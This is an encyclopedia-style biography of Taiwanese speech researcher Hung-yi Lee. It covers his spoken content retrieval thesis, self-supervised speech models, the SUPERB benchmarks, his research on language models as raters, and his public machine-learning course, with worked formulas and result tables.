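# Hung-yi Lee: speech researcher and public teacher of AI in Taiwan

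## Training, early posts and the doctoral work on searching speech

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅, born 1986) is a professor of electrical engineering at National Taiwan University (NTU) in Taipei, with a second appointment in computer science. He runs a laboratory for speech processing and machine learning, and his free course videos in Mandarin reach a wide audience.

In machine learning, a computer program works out its rules from examples instead of a programmer writing them. A neural network is a machine-learning model made of many simple connected units, whose connection strengths change during training until the outputs fit the examples. A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and usually then trained to follow instructions. Automatic speech recognition is software that turns recorded speech into text. Lee's research career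 started with speech recognition and the practical problem of handling its errors.

### Degrees and posts

Lee earned his bachelor's degree in 2008, his master's in 2010 and his doctorate in 2012, all at NTU. Lin-shan Lee supervised his master's and doctoral theses. The older Lee, a Stanford-trained engineer and a professor at NTU since 1982, had developed several of the earliest spoken-language systems for Chinese, including text-to-speech, dictation and voice search.

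From September 2012 to August 2013, Hung-yi Lee was a postdoctoral fellow at the Research Center for Information Technology Innovation of Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. From September 2013 to July 2014, he worked in the Spoken Language Systems Group of MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). He describes himself as a "visiting scientist" at MIT on his National Taiwan University page, *Hung-yi Lee*.

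He joined the NTU faculty as an assistant professor on 1 August 2014, became an associate professor on 28 September 2019 and a full professor on 22 September 2023, according to his entry in the NTU Scholars database, National Taiwan University's *Hung-Yi Lee*. A departmental page, National Taiwan University's *Biography of Hung-Yi Lee*, still lists him as an assistant professor, while the university's *Profile of Hung-Yi Lee* gives his current rank.

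### How recognition errors become search errors

Lee's doctoral thesis, *Spoken Content Retrieval* (2012), is about searching recordings for passages that match a query, using the audio itself. Systems at the time usually transcribed the whole archive with a speech recogniser, then searched the transcripts with an ordinary text search engine. When the recogniser got a word wrong, the search engine missed it or found it in the wrong place.

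In a well-known series of US evaluations on broadcast news, recognisers got 15 to 20% of words wrong, and searching their output worked almost as well as searching human transcripts, so for a while the problem looked solved. But newsreaders speak clearly from a script. On telephone calls, meetings and lectures, error rates sometimes passed 50%, and the two-stage design worked poorly.

Researchers already had a partial fix. A recogniser can keep its runner-up guesses as well as its best one, in a lattice, which is a network of alternative word sequences with a probability for each. The search engine then ranks each segment of audio by the number of times it expects the query to occur there:

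S(Q, x) = Σᵤ N(u, Q) · P(u | x)

Here Q is the query, x is the segment, u ranges over the word sequences in the lattice, N(u, Q) is the number of times the query appears in u, and P(u | x) is the probability that u is what the speaker said. Suppose the recogniser assigns a probability of 0.6 to a sentence without the query word and 0.4 to one that contains it once. The segment scores 0.4 and stays in the results, even though the most probable transcript doesn't contain the word.

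Lattices help less as recognition gets worse, because the right word has a low probability and appears among many wrong ones. Lee compared recognition to quantization, a kind of rounding, because it turns many different sounds into the same word symbol. The differences between those sounds are missing from the text but remain in the recording, so the thesis goes back to the sound at search time and treats recognition and retrieval as one system. Lee justified this partly by arguing that errors in spontaneous speech would make highly accurate transcription "never possible". That was a strong claim even in 2012, and recognisers have improved a great deal since.

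Lin-shan Lee's group had built the NTU Virtual Instructor, a search system for recorded lectures from NTU courses. A student could type a term such as "Viterbi", the name of an algorithm, get a list of matching segments, and play one segment or the whole class. The system accepted queries in both Mandarin and English because NTU lecturers mostly spoke Mandarin but used English technical terms. It also split courses into topics, picked out key terms and produced summaries.

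### The test recordings and the score

The main test archive was 33 hours of noisy, unscripted recordings from one NTU course by one lecturer. In the first set of experiments, Lee used 80 one-word Chinese queries, and another 20 for setting parameters. The task was spoken term detection, the narrowest form of the problem, in which a segment counts as relevant if the speaker says the query term in it.

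Lee scored the results by mean average precision (MAP), a number from 0 to 1 that measures how near the top a system ranks the relevant results. For example, a system might place a query's four relevant segments at ranks 1, 2, 4 and 8. The share of the list that is relevant, counted down to each of those ranks, is 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/8, which averages 0.8125. If the last relevant segment moved up from rank 8 to rank 5, its share would be 4/5 and the average would rise to 0.8875. MAP is the mean of these averages over all the queries.

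Lee ran the same recordings through three acoustic models to test how recognition accuracy affected his methods. An acoustic model is the part of a recogniser that estimates how well a stretch of sound fits a given word. The first was trained on 24.6 hours of clean read speech by 200 other people, and the recogniser got only 50.26% of characters right with it. The other two were versions of the first, adapted lightly and then more thoroughly with about 20 minutes of speech from the lecture course, and their accuracies were 62.55% and 72.93%. Before Lee applied his methods, the three models gave MAP scores of 0.4819, 0.6189 and 0.7307.

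### Retuning the recogniser from the searcher's choices

The first remedy uses relevance feedback, in which the user marks which of the first results are relevant, or the system assumes that some are, and the system uses this information to improve the search. Text search engines had done this for decades, typically by adjusting the query, but Lee adjusted the recogniser. When a user marks some results as right and others as wrong, the system changes the acoustic model so that the right ones score higher, recomputes the scores, and reorders only the results the user has not judged.

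Ordinary acoustic training needs transcripts and aims at getting words right. Here the system has no transcripts, only yes or no for a few segments, and the aim is a better ranking. Lee tried four training targets, each mending a fault in the one before:

1. Raise the scores of the relevant segments. This ignores the irrelevant ones.
2. Widen the total gap in score between relevant and irrelevant segments. This can waste effort on pairs already in the right order, which does nothing for MAP.
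3. Increase the number of pairs in the right order, using a smooth approximation that an optimiser can handle.
4. Do the same, but also push relevant segments above the ones nobody has judged, most of which are probably irrelevant. This guards against fitting a handful of examples too closely.

The fourth worked best overall. Given judgements on only the top five results, it raised MAP with all three acoustic models. Retuning based on the record of earlier searches also helped with queries that nobody had made before.

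The idea goes back to Lee's master's thesis, which the university's repository lists under the spelling Li (2010). In it he combined retuning with other kinds of feedback and raised MAP on the hardest condition from 0.4819 to 0.5433 with five judged segments, and to 0.5514 with a history of 60 earlier queries. *Integrating Recognition and Retrieval With Relevance Feedback for Spoken Term Detection* (Lee, Chen and Lee, 2012) presents a fuller version. The last row of the table is from that paper and includes a history of 40 earlier queries.

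| | Unadapted model | Light adaptation | Fuller adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters right | 50.26% | 62.55% | 72.93% |
| MAP before feedback | 0.4819 | 0.6189 | 0.7307 |
| Retuned from five judgements | 0.5106 | 0.6416 | 0.7504 |
| Retuned from 75 earlier queries | 0.5099 | 0.6419 | 0.7459 |
| Several kinds of feedback combined | 0.5601 | 0.6751 | 0.7640 |

Adapting the system with twenty minutes of the lecturer's speech raised its score from 0.4819 to 0.6189, while the feedback methods combined raised it only to 0.5601. Lee and colleagues argued that speech for adaptation is hard to get and tedious to label, whereas clicking on five results is easy, and that the gains from the two approaches add up. Their argument seems right for an archive with thousands of speakers, but less so for one course by one professor. The experiments also assumed that the user judged all five results correctly,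 which real users would not do.

Most people never mark search results as relevant, so one alternative is to assume that the system's top results are. When Lee retuned the acoustic model on that assumption, MAP did not improve. The top results already had the highest scores, so there was little to learn from them. An acoustic model also has thousands of parameters, enough to fit wrong assumptions about relevance as well as right ones.

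### A classifier for each query

Lee's second remedy keeps the assumption but uses a simpler model. The system runs the search, treats the top-ranked segments as examples of the query term and the bottom-ranked ones as counter-examples, and trains a small classifier for that one query. The classifier is a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that leaves the widest gap between two groups. The system then multiplies each segment's original score by the classifier's output and shows the user only the reordered list.

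The classifier uses the audio where the recogniser found a possible match for the query, not the recogniser's text. Lee first averaged the acoustic measurements over the whole word, which brought no improvement because it blurred the word's sounds together. He got the best results by averaging within each of the short states into which the recogniser divides a speech sound, then joining those averages in sequence.

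For these tests Lee used the same lectures but 162 queries, so the starting scores differ from those above. With the top ten and bottom ten segments as examples, MAP rose from 0.4536 to 0.5194 with the unadapted acoustic model, from 0.5539 to 0.6381 with light adaptation, and from 0.7111 to 0.7602 with fuller adaptation. A fourth model, trained on 12 hours of the same lecturer's speech, started at 0.8041 and reached only 0.8197. Although average scores rose, results got worse for 14 to 16% of queries with the first three models and for 28% with the fourth.

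Some of the assumed examples are bound to be wrong, so Lee gave more weight to a segment if the segments that sounded most like it were mostly in the same group. With the unadapted model, this raised the best score to 0.5366. Lee also tried AdaBoost, a popular method that concentrates on the examples hardest to classify, but it did worse than no classifier at all, presumably because the hardest examples here were often mislabelled.

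The journal version, *Enhanced Spoken Term Detection Using Support Vector Machines and Weighted Pseudo Examples* (Lee and Lee, 2013), justifies the method by its data requirements. Earlier classifiers for this task needed a labelled set of training queries that resembled the archive, which is hard to collect when the recordings come from many different sources. This method instead takes its examples for each query from the archive itself.

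### Re-ranking over a graph

The third remedy compares every retrieved segment with every other, instead of dividing them into assumed right and assumed wrong. The same word should sound similar whether two people say it or one person says it twice. The system makes the comparisons using dynamic time warping, which stretches and squeezes two sequences to line them up before measuring how far apart they are. It then builds a graph in which each segment is a node and each link records how similar two segments are. A segment's score rises if it sounds like others that score well.

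Write S(i) for the first-pass score of segment i, and W(j→i) for the similarity of j to i divided by the total of all the similarities on links leaving j. The graph score G satisfies

G(i) = (1 − α) · S(i) + α · Σⱼ G(j) · W(j→i)

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the neighbours count. Since each G depends on the others, the system starts from any values and repeats the calculation until they stop changing. The final score mixes old and new:

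S′(i) = S(i)^(1−δ) · G(i)^δ

Lee set δ to 0.9, which puts most of the weight on the graph. *Improved open-vocabulary spoken content retrieval with word and subword lattices* (Lee, Chou and Lee, 2014) compares the method to PageRank, which ranks web pages by the links between them.

Here is an invented illustration with three segments. The speaker really says the query term in A and B, but the recogniser is unsure about B. In C the speaker says something else that the recogniser has mistaken for it. A and B sound alike, with a similarity of 0.8, and C has a similarity of only 0.2 to each of them. A's links add up to 1.0, so it passes 0.8 of its score to B and 0.2 to C, and B does likewise with A and C. C's links add up to 0.4, so it passes half its score to each. With α at 0.5, the three equations are:

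G(A) = 0.45 + 0.40 · G(B) + 0.25 · G(C)

G(B) = 0.20 + 0.40 · G(A) + 0.25 · G(C)

G(C) = 0.25 + 0.10 · G(A) + 0.10 · G(B)

| Segment | First-pass score S | Graph score G | Final score S′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| B (correct) | 0.40 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| C (false alarm) | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.40 |

B overtakes C because it sounds like A, which the recogniser was sure about.

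Lee tested this on the lectures with 275 queries of one to three words and a new set of acoustic models. MAP rose from 0.5596 to 0.6783 with a model trained without the lecturer's speech, from 0.7956 to 0.8337 with an adapted one, and from 0.8424 to 0.8717 with one trained on the lecturer's own speech. The graph also beat a simpler method that compares each segment directly with the assumed right and wrong ones, even though Lee had tuned that method on the test queries. However, the test conditions were favourable, because the recogniser's vocabulary covered every word in the archive and its language model had been trained on transcripts of the same course.

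A harder test used 110 English words missing from the recogniser's vocabulary, which the system had to find by their syllables. In the best set-up, the graph raised mean average precision (MAP) from 0.3806 to 0.4840, but the simpler method raised it to 0.4967. Lee suspected that first-pass scores are too noisy for such words, which would hurt the graph method more because it uses the scores themselves, while the simpler method uses only their order. He wanted evidence from other recordings before accepting that explanation.

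### Comparing the methods, and what came after

Each method was tested on the lectures with its own queries and baseline, so the gains there do not show which is best. To compare them, Lee ran them all on 198 hours of Taiwanese television news with 160 queries. The baseline MAP was 0.6302. Retuning the acoustic model raised it to 0.6482, the classifier to 0.6572, the direct comparison of sounds to 0.6577 and the graph to 0.6685. Retuning came last even though it was the only method that had correct judgements from a user. However, it had to leave the judged results in place at the top of the list, where MAP is most sensitive. Lee thought it was too early to say which method was best. The gains on news are much smaller than the best ones on lectures, and the news recordings, with many speakers in varied conditions, are closer to what an internet search engine would have to handle.

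The last part of the thesis is about finding recordings related to a query even if they don't contain its words. Someone who types "airplane" would probably also want a recording about aircraft in which nobody says "airplane". Text search handled this with methods such as adding related words to the query or the document, but these methods rely on word counts, which recognition errors distort. Lee used the graph to correct the counts. On 5,047 news stories, with queries from 22 graduate students, searching the recogniser's best transcripts gave a MAP of 0.4519, compared with 0.6216 for transcripts made by people. Lattices and corrected counts raised the first figure to 0.4706, and adding related words raised it to 0.5069, still well below the result for human transcripts.

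In 2015 Lee returned to the subject in a long overview article, *Spoken Content Retrieval: Beyond Cascading Speech Recognition with Text Retrieval*, written with Lin-shan Lee, Chun-an Chan and James Glass, the head of the MIT group he had visited. It sorted the field's work into five directions. Three match the thesis: changing the recogniser to suit the search, using information in the sound that is missing from the transcript, and searching by meaning. The fourth was interactive search, in which the system presents its results so that the user can guide the search. The fifth was matching a spoken query directly against recordings, without a speech recogniser.

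## The laboratory and its research on learning from unlabelled speech

Lee's doctoral work showed how much a little hand-labelled speech can help, but most languages have very little of it. Much of the recent work at his NTU laboratory, the Speech Processing and Machine Learning Laboratory, aims to reduce the amount needed.

Besides speech recognition, National Taiwan University's page on the laboratory, *Prof. Hung-yi LEE*, lists speech synthesis, voice conversion, cleaning up noisy recordings and answering spoken questions. Each task normally needs its own labelled examples in each language, and the world has more than 7,000 languages.

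Unlabelled recordings are much cheaper than labelled ones. In self-supervised learning, a model trains on unlabelled data by predicting parts of the data from other parts. Researchers first train the model on a large amount of untranscribed audio, then use a small labelled set to adapt it to a particular task.

### Mockingjay and TERA

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Mockingjay*, adapted a method from BERT, a language model that learns by filling in blanked-out words. All five authors, including Lee, were at NTU. Training works like this:

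1. Software divides a recording into frames, one every hundredth of a second, and measures the energy of each frame in a range of pitch bands.
2. It picks 15% of the frames at random. It usually sets them to zero, but 10% of the time it swaps in random frames and 10% of the time it changes nothing, because the finished network will have to work on unaltered speech.
3. It hides frames in runs, seven at a time in the smaller of two versions. Neighbouring frames are so alike that the network could otherwise fill a gap by copying the frame next to it.
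4. The network reads the sound on both sides of each gap and estimates the original frames.
5. Training adjusts the network to reduce the L1 loss, which is the total absolute difference between the estimate and the original:

L = Σₜ Σ_f |x(t, f) − y(t, f)|

Here x(t, f) is the true energy of frame t in band f, y(t, f) is the network's estimate, and the sum covers the selected frames. If the true values in three bands are 3, 5 and 2 and the network outputs 2, 5 and 4, the loss is 1 + 0 + 2 = 3. The true values come from the recording, so nobody has to label the data.

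After training, the researchers remove the layers that produced the estimates. For each frame, the remaining network produces a list of numbers, called a representation, which a small classifier can use in place of the raw measurements. The researchers can then use the labelled data to train only the classifier, keeping the network frozen, or to train both, which is called fine-tuning.

In the main test, a classifier had to identify which of 72 speech sounds each frame of an English audiobook contained. The fine-tuned Mockingjay network got 57.9% of frames right with only about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) of labelled speech. A linear classifier using ordinary sound measurements got 49.1% with 360 hours. That was a striking result in 2019, though the comparison favours Mockingjay because it sets a network with 21 million adjustable parameters against a linear classifier. When the same network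 was frozen and all 360 hours of labels were used, accuracy was about 61%.

Mockingjay's results got worse when the team added 500 hours of noisier recordings to its training data. In *TERA*, Liu, Li and Lee (2020) blamed the training task, because a network that must reproduce the sound exactly has to remember the noise as well. TERA keeps Mockingjay's gaps in time and adds two other alterations: blanking out up to 16 adjacent pitch bands, out of 80, for the whole recording, and adding random noise to the energy values. The network must reconstruct the entire original from the altered version, again with an L1 loss.

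The team trained networks with every combination of the three alterations. Gaps in time helped most with recognising speech sounds, and missing pitch bands with telling speakers apart. Added noise gave smaller gains on most tasks. TERA kept improving when the team added the noisier recordings.

For speech recognition, the team pre-trained TERA on 960 hours of untranscribed audiobooks and then used 100 hours of transcribed speech. A recogniser using conventional sound features got 6.25% of words wrong on the test recordings. The error rate fell to 6.01% with a frozen TERA network and to 5.84% with a fine-tuned one. Facebook's wav2vec 2.0, a much larger network, had reached 2.3% with the same amount of transcribed speech, though with a different language model. Liu and colleagues pointed out that wav2vec 2.0 needed 128 high-end graphics processors and TERA needed one, a difference that mattered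 to a university laboratory.

### SUPERB: one network, ten tasks

By 2021 there were many such networks and no fair way to compare them, because each group tested its own on different data with different add-ons. In *SUPERB*, Yang, Chi and colleagues (2021) proposed a common benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and scoring rules for comparing models. Eleven of the 20 authors were at NTU, including the first author, Shu-wen Yang, and Lee, who was listed last. The others were at MIT, Facebook, Johns Hopkins, Amazon and Carnegie Mellon.

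| Task | What the system must do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Phoneme recognition | Write down the speech sounds | Phone error rate |
| Speech recognition | Write down the words | Word error rate |
| Keyword spotting | Detect a few preset words | Accuracy |
| Query by example | Find a spoken query in recordings | A value balancing misses and false alarms |
| Speaker identification | Pick the speaker from a known set | Accuracy |
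| Speaker verification | Decide whether two recordings share a speaker | Equal error rate |
| Speaker diarization | Work out who is speaking when | Diarization error rate |
| Intent classification | Work out what a command asks for | Accuracy |
| Slot filling | Pick out details, such as a departure city | F1 score and character error rate |
| Emotion recognition | Choose neutral, happy, sad or angry | Accuracy |

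The shared network stays frozen throughout. For nearly every task, the researchers train a small "head", which takes the network's output and produces the answer. Different layers of a network carry different information, so the head starts with a weighted average of them all:

h̃ₜ = Σₗ αₗ · hₜ,ₗ

where hₜ,ₗ is the output of layer l at frame t, and the weights αₗ add up to 1. Each task learns its own weights. For five of the tasks the rest of the head is a single linear layer, while speech recognition gets a small recurrent network. Query by example needs no trained head at all. It uses dynamic time warping, as Lee's thesis had.

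The laboratory's own models did not do well. This selection of results compares them with ordinary sound measurements and with two Facebook models, wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Lower scores are better except for intent.

| Model | Unlabelled audio | Phone errors | Word errors | Intent correct | Speaker verification errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary measurements | none | 82.0% | 23.2% | 9.1% | 9.6% |
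| Mockingjay | 360 h | 70.2% | 22.8% | 34.3% | 11.7% |
| TERA | 960 h | 49.2% | 18.2% | 58.4% | 15.9% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 960 h | 5.7% | 6.4% | 92.4% | 6.0% |
| HuBERT Base | 960 h | 5.4% | 6.4% | 98.3% | 5.1% |
| HuBERT Large | 60,000 h | 3.5% | 3.6% | 98.8% | 6.0% |

HuBERT Base learned from the same amount of audio as TERA and made about a ninth as many phone errors. What the networks had to predict probably matters more than their size. HuBERT Base is over four times as big as TERA, but the version of Mockingjay in this test was nearly as big as HuBERT Base, so size can't be the whole explanation.

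*Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) provides useful terms for the difference. Lee was one of four equal contributors to this long review, which has 12 authors. It divides the methods into three families. Generative methods, such as Mockingjay and TERA, reconstruct the original sound. Contrastive methods, such as wav2vec 2.0, pick the true missing piece from a set of decoys. Predictive methods, such as HuBERT, predict which cluster of similar sounds the missing piece belongs to. Contrastive and predictive methods don't require the network to reproduce every detail.

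According to the review, methods for text don't carry straight over to speech because speech has no marked word boundaries or fixed vocabulary and can run to hundreds of frames a second. Speech tasks also have conflicting requirements, since a recogniser should ignore who is speaking and a speaker-identification system should ignore the words.

### What the benchmark can miss

A SUPERB score measures a network together with a particular head. In *Speech Self-Supervised Representation Benchmarking* (2023), an outside group, Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, tested nine networks with heads like SUPERB's and then with different ones. A rank correlation of 1 between the two sets of results would mean that changing the heads did not affect the ranking. The correlation was 0.97 for speech recognition on audiobooks, 0.75 for speaker verification, 0.34 for emotion recognition, and only 0.15 for speech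 recognition in Basque.

The group had closely reproduced SUPERB's published results on two tasks before changing anything, so a faulty copy of the benchmark is an unlikely explanation. They also worried that small heads lead developers to build needlessly large shared networks, which have to do work that a head could do. SUPERB had tracks in which entrants could choose their own heads, but nobody had entered them. A follow-up, *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (2023), recommended larger heads in various scenarios.

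A year earlier, Lee's collaborators had been more positive about their method: in *SUPERB-SG*, Tsai, Chang and colleagues (2022) varied the heads and the amount of labelled data and judged it robust. They mainly wanted to add five harder tasks, which were speech translation, recognition of other languages and spontaneous conversation, voice conversion, separating two speakers, and removing noise. The networks barely differed on noise removal, and the ordinary measurements did about as well as many of them.

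Later versions dealt with other gaps:

- **Cost and overfitting.** Feng, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *SUPERB @ SLT 2022*, ran a challenge that also measured how much computing each model needed, and summarised 14 entries. The organisers used privately recorded test data for some tasks, so that developers could not tune their models to the public set.
- **Language.** *ML-SUPERB* (2023) extended the approach to 143 languages, for speech recognition and for identifying the language.
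- **Expense of testing.** *MiniSUPERB* (2023) cut the computation by more than 97% and still produced nearly the same ranking, with a correlation of 0.954 to the original SUPERB results.

*ML-SUPERB* also gives the formula for combining the tasks into one number. It rescales each score so that the ordinary measurements get 0 and the best model gets 1,000, then averages over tasks. With the figures in the table above, TERA would get about 420 for phoneme recognition and about −1,400 for speaker verification, where it did worse than the ordinary measurements. Because one bad task can greatly lower a model's total, it is worth looking at the separate scores.

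Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, evaluated 33 models on 15 tasks. Fourteen of the models were new submissions from the research community. They found that some differences between models were not statistically significant, and recommended significance tests before drawing strong conclusions from a ranking. They also acknowledged a bias towards clean English audiobooks, on which most of the models had trained. They kept the small heads mainly to limit the computing power needed, since fine-tuning one large wav2vec 2.0 model takes four to eight graphics processors, while SUPERB's method needs only one. That is a fair defence of the design, but the rankings still depend just as much on the heads.

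### The 2022 summer workshop

In 2020 Lee also co-organised a special session on these methods at the Interspeech conference and a workshop on them at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, according to Taiwan AI Academy's *VIP / Speakers*. In October 2022 an IEEE journal published a special issue on the subject, which included the review. Lee, Watanabe and colleagues (2022) wrote the issue's *Editorial of Special Issue on Self-Supervised Learning for Speech and Audio Processing*.

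From June to August 2022 he led a team at JSALT, an annual summer workshop that Johns Hopkins University started in 1995. Earlier workshops had produced widely used software, including the speech recognition toolkit Kaldi. According to National Taiwan University's *2022 Eighth Frederick Jelinek Memorial Summer Workshop*, Lee's proposal was one page long, but applicants had to present their ideas three times and revise them twice over three days, before a committee of 34 people from universities, companies and the US government. The committee chose three projects, including Lee's on using pre-trained models for speech processing. His team had members from NTU, Edinburgh, Carnegie Mellon, Johns Hopkins, MIT, Singapore's A*STAR and several other institutions.

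The team worked on making pre-trained models more efficient and general, and on finding new uses for them and ways to use them with fewer resources. In his slides *Recent Progress of Self-supervised Learning for Speech Processing*, Lee counts two papers at Interspeech and five at SLT, a workshop on spoken language technology.

### Language models as raters

Systems that write text are also hard to evaluate, because automatic scores miss much of what makes writing good and human raters are expensive and inconsistent. In *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* (2023), Lee and Cheng-Han Chiang, then a doctoral student at NTU, gave language models the same instructions and questions as human raters. They submitted the paper in January 2023 and believed they were the first to propose the idea, though similar papers appeared while theirs was under review.

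They took 200 story prompts from an online forum, each with a story by a person and one by GPT-2, an early and fairly weak language model. Three English teachers and four language models rated each story from 1 to 5 for grammar, cohesion, enjoyment and relevance to the prompt. These are the average ratings for cohesion and enjoyment:

| Rater | Cohesion, human stories | Cohesion, GPT-2 stories | Enjoyment, human stories | Enjoyment, GPT-2 stories |
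|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 4.29 | 3.19 | 3.78 | 2.59 |
| ChatGPT | 3.55 | 2.48 | 2.44 | 1.59 |
| text-davinci-003 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 3.99 | 3.84 |
| text-curie-001 | 2.82 | 2.82 | 2.85 | 2.86 |

Like the teachers, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003, another OpenAI model, rated the human stories higher on all four qualities. Neither the weaker text-curie-001 nor a fourth model, T0, showed a real preference. Chiang and Lee described text-davinci-003's preference as clear, and it was statistically significant, but the model rated the human stories 0.15 points higher on enjoyment, while the teachers rated them 1.19 points higher.

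Text-davinci-003 and the teachers agreed less on individual stories. The rank correlation between their ratings of the human-written stories was 0.38 for relevance and 0.14 for grammar. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.14 means they would put about 57 of every 100 pairs of stories in the same order, compared with 50 by chance. The teachers didn't agree much with each other about grammar either. The experiment therefore supports using a language model to compare two systems over many texts, but gives much less support for trusting its rating of any one text.

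In a second experiment, the raters judged news headlines in which software had swapped words for synonyms to fool a classifier. ChatGPT gave higher scores than the teachers did, but it also rated the altered headlines much lower than the originals.

Paying a teacher to rate 200 stories cost $140, and the whole human evaluation took over a week, while text-davinci-003 cost less than $5 and took a few hours. Chiang and Lee warned against using models where the rating depends on facts. They also noted that safety training can bias models. ChatGPT, for example, tended to give violent or rude stories low marks for enjoyment. They recommended using models for quick checks during development and having people judge a system before its release. The models they tested are long out of date, but language models are still unreliable raters. *Noisy but Valid* (2026), which cites their paper, is about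 getting statistically sound results from imperfect language-model judges.

### Testing models that listen

A spoken language model is a language model that takes in or produces speech as well as text. The user gives it a recording and an instruction, such as "identify the speaker's emotion", and it answers in words, so researchers can test it without training a separate head for each task. *Which Evaluation for Which Model?* (2025), a catalogue of speech tests, lists the original SUPERB as a benchmark for frozen speech models.

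The laboratory's benchmark for the newer kind is Dynamic-SUPERB. Its first version had 55 tasks, and in all of them the model had to choose from a set of categories. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) expanded it to 180 tasks in *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2*, including tasks with numerical or free-form answers and some on music and environmental sounds. Most of the 80 authors were at NTU, and Lee was again the last author. Between March and July 2024 they invited researchers anywhere to propose tasks, received more than 140 proposals and accepted over 120.

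No model did well on every kind of task. SALMONN-13B was good at recognising English speech and Qwen2-Audio-7B-Instruct at recognising emotion, but neither model did as well on the wider range of speech tasks. Spoken language models beat models built for music on some music tasks. These results are for 2024 models, so they are weak evidence of what the best systems can do now.

The new format removes SUPERB's dependence on heads. But models answer in free text and in different styles, so Huang and colleagues used a language model to help score the answers. The results therefore depend partly on that model's scoring, which is the problem that Chiang and Lee studied.

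Lee has kept working on evaluation since. With Chih-Kai Yang and Neo S. Ho, he published *Towards Holistic Evaluation of Large Audio-Language Models* (2025), a survey of how researchers test these models. He also co-wrote a paper on judges for models that handle images. The team merged a vision-language model with a reward model for text, which scores answers by how much people would like them. The merged model judged better than either one alone and needed no further training.

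Perplexity, a standard score for language models, measures how well a model predicts each successive piece of a sequence. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) criticises judging spoken language models by a single perplexity score for a whole sequence.

### Scientific honours

In April 2025 the International Speech Communication Association (ISCA) announced that it had elected Lee a Fellow, one of eight chosen from 13 candidates. ISCA (2025) cited his "pioneering contributions to speech self-supervised learning (SSL) and establishing community benchmarks". Judging by the SUPERB results, the benchmarks are the stronger reason for the award, because other groups' models soon outperformed Mockingjay and TERA, while researchers kept extending and debating SUPERB.

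Lee also sits on ISCA's board, according to National Taiwan University. He has received the Ta-You Wu Memorial Award, which Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council gives to younger researchers. His students won best paper awards at Interspeech 2018 and SLT 2022.

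## The course videos: how they teach and how the audience grew

The earliest recorded lectures on Lee's course pages date from autumn 2015, a year after he joined the NTU faculty. The heading of National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning and having it deep and structured 2015 Spring* (2015) has the wrong season, since the lectures ran from 18 September 2015 to 8 January 2016. Students could download most of them as MP4 files. About a third dealt with structured learning, in which the output is something with many parts, such as a sentence, rather than a single label.

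A year later Lee taught a broader introductory course and put the recordings on YouTube. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2016 Fall* (2016) links to them, starting with a "learning map" on 30 September and ending with a lecture on deep reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. He also gave a one-day public course on deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. It drew audiences of 350 four times in 2016. His former page at National Taiwan University describes it as the first open course on deep learning in Taiwan. He also taught at companies, including the chipmakers TSMC and MediaTek.

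The university course grew along with the field. An undated older syllabus, National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning*, has a group project and seven assignments, each with programming and theory. By 2021 the course had fifteen assignments, separate classes in Mandarin and English, and guest lectures on privacy and quantum machine learning, according to National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2021 Spring* (2021).

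### Recordings first, new material in class

By 2022 Lee no longer needed to give the basic lectures live. In *機器學習課程速覽* ("A Quick Look at the Machine Learning Course"), his slides for the opening class, he told students that all fifteen lectures were already online, each with its own assignment. Class time was for new material unrelated to the assignments.

The first five lectures covered supervised learning, where every training example comes with the right answer. The next two covered methods that need fewer of those answers, and most of the rest dealt with what happens after a model scores well. In a lecture on unfamiliar data, Lee showed a system whose accuracy fell from 99.5% to 57.5% when the test images were of a different kind from the training images. In another, on deliberate attacks, a classifier labelled a photo "tiger cat" with a confidence of 0.64 and then, after the photo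 was slightly altered, "star fish" with 1.00. Lee multiplied the difference between the two pictures by 50 to make it visible.

In the practical assignments, students predicted COVID-19 cases, identified speech sounds and speakers, translated text and generated anime faces. The teaching assistants supplied working code, which students had to improve. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2023 Spring* (2023) shows the same fifteen-part plan a year later and links each assignment to the recordings that students needed to watch first.

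### Machine learning as the search for a function

For years, Lee has opened with much the same explanation, that machine learning is roughly "looking for a function". A function turns an input into an output. For speech recognition, the input is a recording and the output might be "How are you". For the board game Go, the input is the current position and the output is the next move.

According to a viewer's notes on the introductory YouTube lecture, Lee divides the search into three steps:

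1. Define a set of functions. This set is the model.
2. Define how good a function is.
3. Pick the best function in the set.

In an invented example based on the COVID-19 assignment, the aim is to predict tomorrow's cases, y, from today's, x, using three past pairs: 10 cases followed by 13, 20 followed by 22, and 30 followed by 34.

For the first step, take all the straight lines:

y = w · x + b

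Each choice of the two numbers w and b, called parameters, gives a different function. For the second step, measure how bad a function is by its loss, here the sum of its squared errors on the past data:

L(w, b) = Σᵢ (yᵢ − (w · xᵢ + b))²

The third step is to find the w and b with the lowest loss. The table compares three candidates, and the last has the lowest loss of any straight line for these data.

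| Function | Predictions | Squared errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| y = x | 10, 20, 30 | 9, 4, 16 | 29 |
| y = x + 3 | 13, 23, 33 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 |
| y = 1.05x + 2 | 12.5, 23, 33.5 | 0.25, 1, 0.25 | 1.5 |

If today's count is 40, the best line predicts 44 for tomorrow.

For a straight line, a formula gives the answer at once. Neural networks can have billions of parameters and no such formula, so programs use gradient descent: they work out how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, then move all of them a little in the direction that lowers it. For the line above, the rule is

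w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w, and b ← b − η · ∂L/∂b

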